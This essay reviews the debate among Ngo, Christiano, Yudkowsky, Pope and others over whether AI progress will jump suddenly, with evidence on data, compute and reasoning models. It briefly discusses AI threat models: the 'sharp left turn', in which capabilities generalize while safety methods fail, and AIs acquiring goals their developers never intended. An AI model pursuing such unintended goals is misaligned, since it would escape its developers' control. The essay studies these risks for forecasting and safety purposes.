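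Ngo's last reason was that developers may know which abilities they want and still be unable to train for them. They may struggle to give good feedback, build the right training environment, or get several AIs to interact in the right way. Training would then produce abilities somewhat different from the intended ones, a problem Ngo calls *capabilities misspecification*. He thought developers might build AGI by training on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need high intelligence and hoping that the skills would generalize, as they had with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. If so, people's aim of building useful AI would do little to prevent jumps.

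Christiano had already granted that a single training run can neglect a skill, but denied that the whole machine learning community does. Ngo found this plausible as a description of the past. But he pointed out that alignment problems, in which an AI pursues something its developers didn't intend, had also appeared only in isolated cases, and many researchers still expected them to get worse as systems became more general.

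### Does the searcher's skill matter?

Shah objected that Ngo was comparing how well people and evolution search, while Christiano's argument depends on what they select for. He would expect continuous progress even from people who were as bad at optimizing as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He also thought Ngo had the effect of skill backwards, because people who understand more find more fundamental insights, and those can cause jumps, as seemed to have happened with nuclear weapons.

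Ngo answered that people are clever enough to make big breakthroughs but will spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. Meanwhile, an *overhang* of unused potential, such as cheap computing power, builds up until the missing idea releases it all at once. If people were incapable of big breakthroughs, progress would be smoother. Shah was not persuaded, and said he would find the claim much more believable if Ngo could show that people are not selecting for intelligence.

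I think Shah is right about what Christiano's argument says, but selecting for usefulness isn't quite enough to guarantee smooth progress, because developers can only choose among systems that somebody has built. If nobody builds neural networks, AI can improve steadily by other methods and then jump when someone finally builds one. But usually a few people keep working on an unpopular approach. When it overtakes the popular one, the best performance by any approach starts to improve faster but needn't jump.

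Grace's history of transatlantic travel shows how a jump can happen anyway. Airplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. An AI skill that is useless below some level of reliability could become useful just as suddenly, even if developers were working on it the whole time.

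Capabilities misspecification is a better answer to Shah than overhangs are, because it concerns what developers select for. If they can only train for what they can measure, they are not quite selecting for usefulness.

### How Ngo's expectations have fared

Ngo was largely right that developers would train on what they can measure. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The labs rely less on generalization than Ngo imagined, since they are adding many of the skills deliberately. Patel takes this effort as a sign that the labs are not close to a system that learns as people do.

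Training of this kind may produce uneven abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely in areas where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier, open-ended work. Such unevenness would be capabilities misspecification across a whole field, which Christiano had thought unlikely. Usefulness could rise abruptly if skills from checkable tasks suddenly start to carry over to open-ended work, but it will rise gradually, much as Christiano would expect, if labs close the gap one practice environment at a time.

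Ngo's remark about data has held up less well. In a footnote, he said that perhaps the best argument that AGI needs only simple training tasks was that language is the key ingredient. But he added that language models seemed likely to run short of data "relatively soon". Six years later, people were still predicting the shortage. A reader who shared Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* expected data to run out between 2028 and 2031.

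Developers have learned to get much more out of existing text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, uses small models to compare public training recipes and collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. However, most of the collections were selected from the same scrapes of the web, and better selection can only improve efficiency so far. The experiments did not test whether text written by AI can overcome that limit. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, so progress depends less on new text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it.

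In another footnote, Ngo gave a reason to expect smooth progress. An animal has to be good at everything it must do to survive, but people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so it can be valuable long before it can do a whole job. AI is already valuable in this way in programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports on contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The contributors were working with AI, so these figures don't measure what AI could do alone.

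Gap-filling may only postpone a jump, though. If AI can do nine of a job's ten equally long steps almost instantly but a person still has to do the tenth, the work can go at most ten times as fast. Automating that last step removes the limit, even if the AI needed only a small improvement to do it.

### Has recent progress been smooth?

The broad trend has been fairly smooth, as Christiano's view predicts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, has risen along a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. They also describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. However, information about training compute since 2024 is poor, and an average over many tests can hide a jump in any one skill.

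Smooth results can also come from uneven discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever-larger modern models with two older designs. The modern models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow. A single discovery can therefore look like years of steady invention, as long as budgets keep rising. They conclude that algorithmic progress is more punctuated than the smooth trends suggest.

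The best recent candidate for a jump is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forethought thinks the training behind them, which rewards models for answers that a computer can check, probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. That equals a little over a year and a half of compute growth at the usual rate, which is noticeable but far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

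AI's growing role in AI research could still change the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would become self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 percent per point, but that figure is uncertain and appears to have been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will speed up some parts of model development before others, and the slower parts will hold back the rest.

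## How far should Ngo's critique move the debate, and what came of it?

Ngo wrote that his critique had moved him only slightly toward a very fast takeoff. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought that Ngo should have changed his mind more, given his own numbers. Christiano's reply holds only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. The commenter asked whether Ngo should then be about 85 percent confident that Christiano was wrong and Yudkowsky's argument was right.

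| Could a simple change have given animals culture? | Will developers pursue all such changes? | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | Evolution passed over an easy gain and developers won't, so Christiano's reply works |
| Yes | No | 35% | Developers also leave easy gains untouched, and may cause a jump when they find them |
| No | Yes | 15% | Neglect doesn't explain the human jump, and even diligent developers may meet a similar one |
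| No | No | 35% | AI could jump for either reason |

The commenter's point depends little on whether the two answers are independent. The chance that both are "yes" can't exceed the chance of the less likely "yes", which is 30 percent on Ngo's numbers. Christiano's reply therefore has at least a 70 percent chance of failing.

Ngo replied that his critique is the fourth level of a larger argument. The first level is the claim that AIs will improve themselves very fast. The second supports that claim with the human example, the third rebuts the example by appealing to changing selection pressures, and the fourth, his post, rebuts that rebuttal. He said that with each level we become less sure that we are arguing about the right thing, and we ignore more of the other considerations. The commenter had already suggested, similarly, that Yudkowsky's argument might be wrong for reasons Christiano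 never gave.

Ngo is right that 85 percent is too high for the top claim. If a rebuttal fails, the evidence it was meant to remove counts again, but that evidence may have been weak to begin with. Christiano's bound limits how far the human case should move anyone. With Ngo's 50 percent for the animal question as a rough value of *p*, that case can at most double the odds that intelligence inherently tends to jump. The bound doesn't cover jumps that developers cause by overlooking something, but the history of the Transformer suggests that a late discovery can be valuable without being a large discontinuity. The commenter's calculation matters most to people who had dismissed the chimpanzee comparison because of Christiano's reply.

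Ngo also admitted that he couldn't fully separate his two questions. The possible designs for minds might be full of sudden jumps in usefulness, but people might be clever enough to find a smooth path through them. Or a smooth path might exist, but people might miss it by letting an overhang build up. He didn't know how to define either question without relying on his expectations about the other, so the four rows of the table are less distinct than they look.

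### Why Ngo thought the stakes were small

Ngo thought that even completely resolving the dispute would have relatively few implications for AI safety work, because both sides expect much faster change than most people do. He wanted future work to treat Christiano and Yudkowsky as defenders of a fast takeoff and to compare them with Hanson, who thought AGI would "merely" put the world on a steeper exponential curve.

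On an exponential curve, each doubling takes the same time. If AGI cut the doubling time of world output from about 25 years to 5 years and kept it there, output would grow sixteenfold over the next 20 years. Christiano expects the doubling time to keep shrinking. If doublings took four years, then two, then one, and so on until something stopped the acceleration, they would all fit into eight years.

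Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry did. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. Alexander thinks this makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But steeper exponential growth doesn't require uploads, so Ngo's proposed comparison still makes sense.

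Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views are closer than their debate suggests. When they discussed takeoff in 2021, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked how long AI would take to go from subhuman to superhuman. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought something like two years was likely. Yudkowsky had said that either was possible, depending on when one started counting. Christiano also told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

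The difference between slow and fast takeoff still affects what people should do now. Alexander argues that a slow takeoff would leave time to test weaker AIs and win government support, so the ability to influence policy would matter more. In a fast takeoff, researchers would need to have the technical work ready in advance. Christiano similarly thought in 2021 that early preparation was more useful if takeoff was fast, although he thought the danger of AI with the wrong goals had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed.

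### Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano

The 2021 discussion began partly because Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky went through it section by section in a chat, and Christiano then joined him. Christiano argues in the essay that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing had optimized them to be useful. Yudkowsky attributed this to their not being *general*. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no ape ever needed, so evolution could hardly have trained a species in each of them. The human brain evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but it could also learn these other skills.

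Yudkowsky thought that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small revision of an ape's brain had brought very wide abilities, and that this showed something about minds. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by showing that AI development would differ from evolution and then assuming that it would therefore be smooth.

I think Yudkowsky's argument shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will reach one suddenly. They may first find weaker designs that are useful in their own right. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility but saw no reason to treat it as the default.

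Christiano also disputed what had changed between apes and humans. He guessed that the main difference was brain size, or the number of neurons. Chimpanzees were already extremely smart compared with most animals, he said, and brain size had been growing at an accelerating rate among both primates and birds. He thought it would be quite a coincidence if what made humans special was unrelated to what made chimpanzees special. So he saw humans as continuing a much older trend, and thought the rate of growth had changed mostly because some animals moved into ways of life in which intelligence was more useful.

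Yudkowsky replied that if bigger brains were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long ago, since extra brain tissue would have used a smaller share of their energy than of an ape's. Elephants also have brains several times heavier than ours. Christiano answered that elephants need big brains mostly to run big bodies, and that evolution often fails to produce things that are physically possible. Birds, for instance, get more intelligence from less energy than primates do, so primates could presumably have had better brains.

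Alexander offers a comparison that helps Yudkowsky. By his account, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. So brain size can grow steadily while what a species achieves grows very unevenly. But Christiano can still say that evolution wasn't selecting for mathematics, so the comparison doesn't settle the argument.

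The disagreement about brains matters because Yudkowsky said he would view AI differently if human evolution had been a matter of adding more of the same and getting predictable returns. Intelligence would then be less scary and less unlike other things, he said. However, neither side had a calculation of how fast brains *should* have grown if size was what mattered.

### Would a well-funded field miss something important?

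Ngo's question about developers came up in the same discussion when the two men argued about Go. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and its successors soon became much stronger. Christiano's best guess was that one of them, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which would count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

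Christiano thought this had happened because very few people had put serious resources into Go before. Progress sped up when a large lab took over from individual programmers. He expected the technology leading to transformative AI to attract trillions of dollars, and by then competitors would have found most of the easy improvements. But he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

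Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a busy field. When the Wright brothers built their airplane, people were spending plenty of money on transportation but very little on airplanes. Similarly, AI could attract enormous investment overall while the approach that leads to AGI gets almost none.

This is Ngo's worry about neural networks again, and Christiano's point about trillions of dollars only partly answers it, because the outcome depends on how much of that money goes to approaches that most researchers think won't work. A rich field can afford more of these experiments, but it can also put nearly all its money into the method that currently works best.

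Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would test their views. Christiano expected the value of Codex to grow fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He also expected regulation to keep AI from having much effect on the economy until very late. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't take credit for predicting events when his view ruled out so little in advance.

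### How much weight can the comparison bear?

Ngo's work also led to a review of evolutionary analogies on the Effective Altruism Forum, though not directly through his post. He had published a list of research questions for people outside AI, and one was how to think about human evolution when forecasting takeoff. The reviewer used Ngo's name for Christiano's argument and asked what evidence there was that selection pressures had changed at all, and when. The reviewer thought neither side could win the debate without answers to these questions.

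The reviewer also asked whether optimizing AI for usefulness might produce its own changes in selection pressure. This is a good objection to Christiano. Suppose customers first want a program that labels photographs, and later want one that can run a business. Developers would be selecting for usefulness the whole time, but long-term planning would add almost nothing to usefulness at first and a great deal later. Planning ability could then improve suddenly. Whether overall usefulness also jumped would depend on how useful a slightly worse planner was.

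Another difficulty is that we could only ask these questions on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Even if the right mutations were extraordinarily unlikely, they would have happened in the history of anyone able to wonder about them. Shah mentioned this possibility in his exchange with Ngo. It weakens the inference that small changes with large effects are easy to find, but not Yudkowsky's claim that such a change exists, since one evidently does. The reviewer notes that abilities which evolved separately in several lineages, such as complex learning and memory, are better evidence of what evolves easily.

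Alexander was persuaded that the comparison deserved little weight. He likens evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit wouldn't have forgotten. He also points out that Yudkowsky recommends reasoning about how AI works instead of trading analogies, yet keeps returning to chimpanzees.

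Even the timing depends on how we line up the two histories. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animals first appeared, correspond to the history of AI research since 1955, then the seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split correspond to about one year. Alexander calls this comparison very forced. There is no particular reason to match those two spans.

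### Language models start with human culture

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* also uses Ngo's name for Christiano's argument and gives a more specific reason why AI might not follow the human pattern. It starts from the cultural intelligence hypothesis, according to which the human advantage comes largely from learning from one another.

Early humans faced a circular problem. Being a better learner does little for an ape that has nobody knowledgeable to learn from, and apes that learn poorly don't build up much knowledge. Once our ancestors got past this, better learning and richer culture could reinforce each other. A language model doesn't face this problem because it has an enormous amount of human writing to learn from at the start of training, so any improvement in its ability to use that writing helps immediately. The post therefore predicts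 fairly constant pressure on models to learn from culture, at least until AIs themselves add a lot to human knowledge.

If this is right, it answers part of Ngo's first question in Christiano's favor. Culture may have been nearly useless to an ape with ordinary ape abilities, which Ngo counted in favor of a sudden takeoff. But it was useless partly because there was so little of it, whereas a language model has a great deal of human culture to learn from.

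Ngo acknowledges a gap in the argument, which is that access to knowledge doesn't guarantee smooth improvement in the ability to use it. A model might need several skills at once before it could combine ideas from different sciences, for example. Ngo considers such a sudden change unlikely because language models had been improving steadily.

One reader objected that people had language and abstract thought for perhaps 100,000 years before their capabilities took off about 10,000 years ago, when farming allowed denser populations. The reader suggested that some new source of data could cause a similar takeoff in AI. The objection has become more pressing now that labs train models in practice environments, because the amount of new experience can grow with the computing budget.

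### Did humans just remove a bottleneck?

People came to this debate through Ngo's post and also through the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's capabilities may suddenly become much more general while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Its supporters often cite human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI development doesn't share.

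Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture allows learning to be passed on too. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another version of the essay, Pope estimates how much difference this could make. A brain that makes two small updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

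The estimate shows why progress sped up so much, but not that the change was abrupt. On the same assumptions, if only about one part in a billion of what people learned had survived, culture would have been no faster than evolution. It would then have sped up as people got better at passing things on. Christiano had similarly argued to Yudkowsky in 2021 that we should expect culture to overtake evolution when the two are about equally fast. How sudden the change was therefore depends on how quickly the surviving share rose, which relates to Ngo's question about accurate copying.

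Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers put most of their compute into training one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but compute use grows so fast that reusing old work would save little compute. If each model used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Pope therefore finds it implausible that AI research has a hidden reserve a billion times larger than what it currently uses.

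This directly addresses the kind of overhang Ngo feared, but it rules out only an enormous one. A missing idea worth a factor of 100 would be tiny by Pope's standard but still very important. Pope also thinks a fast takeoff remains possible if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects AI research by AIs to bend progress sharply upward around the time they contribute more than people do, but to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans.

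Pope concludes that once we understand what caused the human jump and see that it doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use evolution in forecasts at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, written after Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Mowshowitz thinks that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. If so, the history we actually had must count at least a little against gradual progress.

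Mowshowitz is right about this, but Christiano's bound still limits how much it matters. Mowshowitz's more important objection concerns the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope left open. An AI that improves the training of other AIs is much like a person who works out how to teach other people. If such an AI matched a human researcher but ran much faster and in many copies, why wouldn't research speed up by orders of magnitude? Pope would have to answer that AI takes over research gradually. Mowshowitz replies that even a gradual handover could take only a few years, which is abrupt compared with the centuries of industrial civilization.

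Mowshowitz also relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who noted that language models couldn't keep learning on their own as people do, but expected future systems to gain this ability. Much of what a model works out while helping one user is lost when the conversation ends, unless the developer saves it and trains on it. This looks like a smaller version of the bottleneck that Pope says AI has already overcome. If developers removed it, millions of copies might pool what they learned at work. The gain could still come gradually, since developers can already save some of this experience and could improve how they use it step by step.

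*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses evolution in a separate argument about what AIs will want. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Training might likewise give an AI desires that its developers never intended. Pope rejects this use of evolution too. But the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, so Christiano could be right about takeoff even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about goals.
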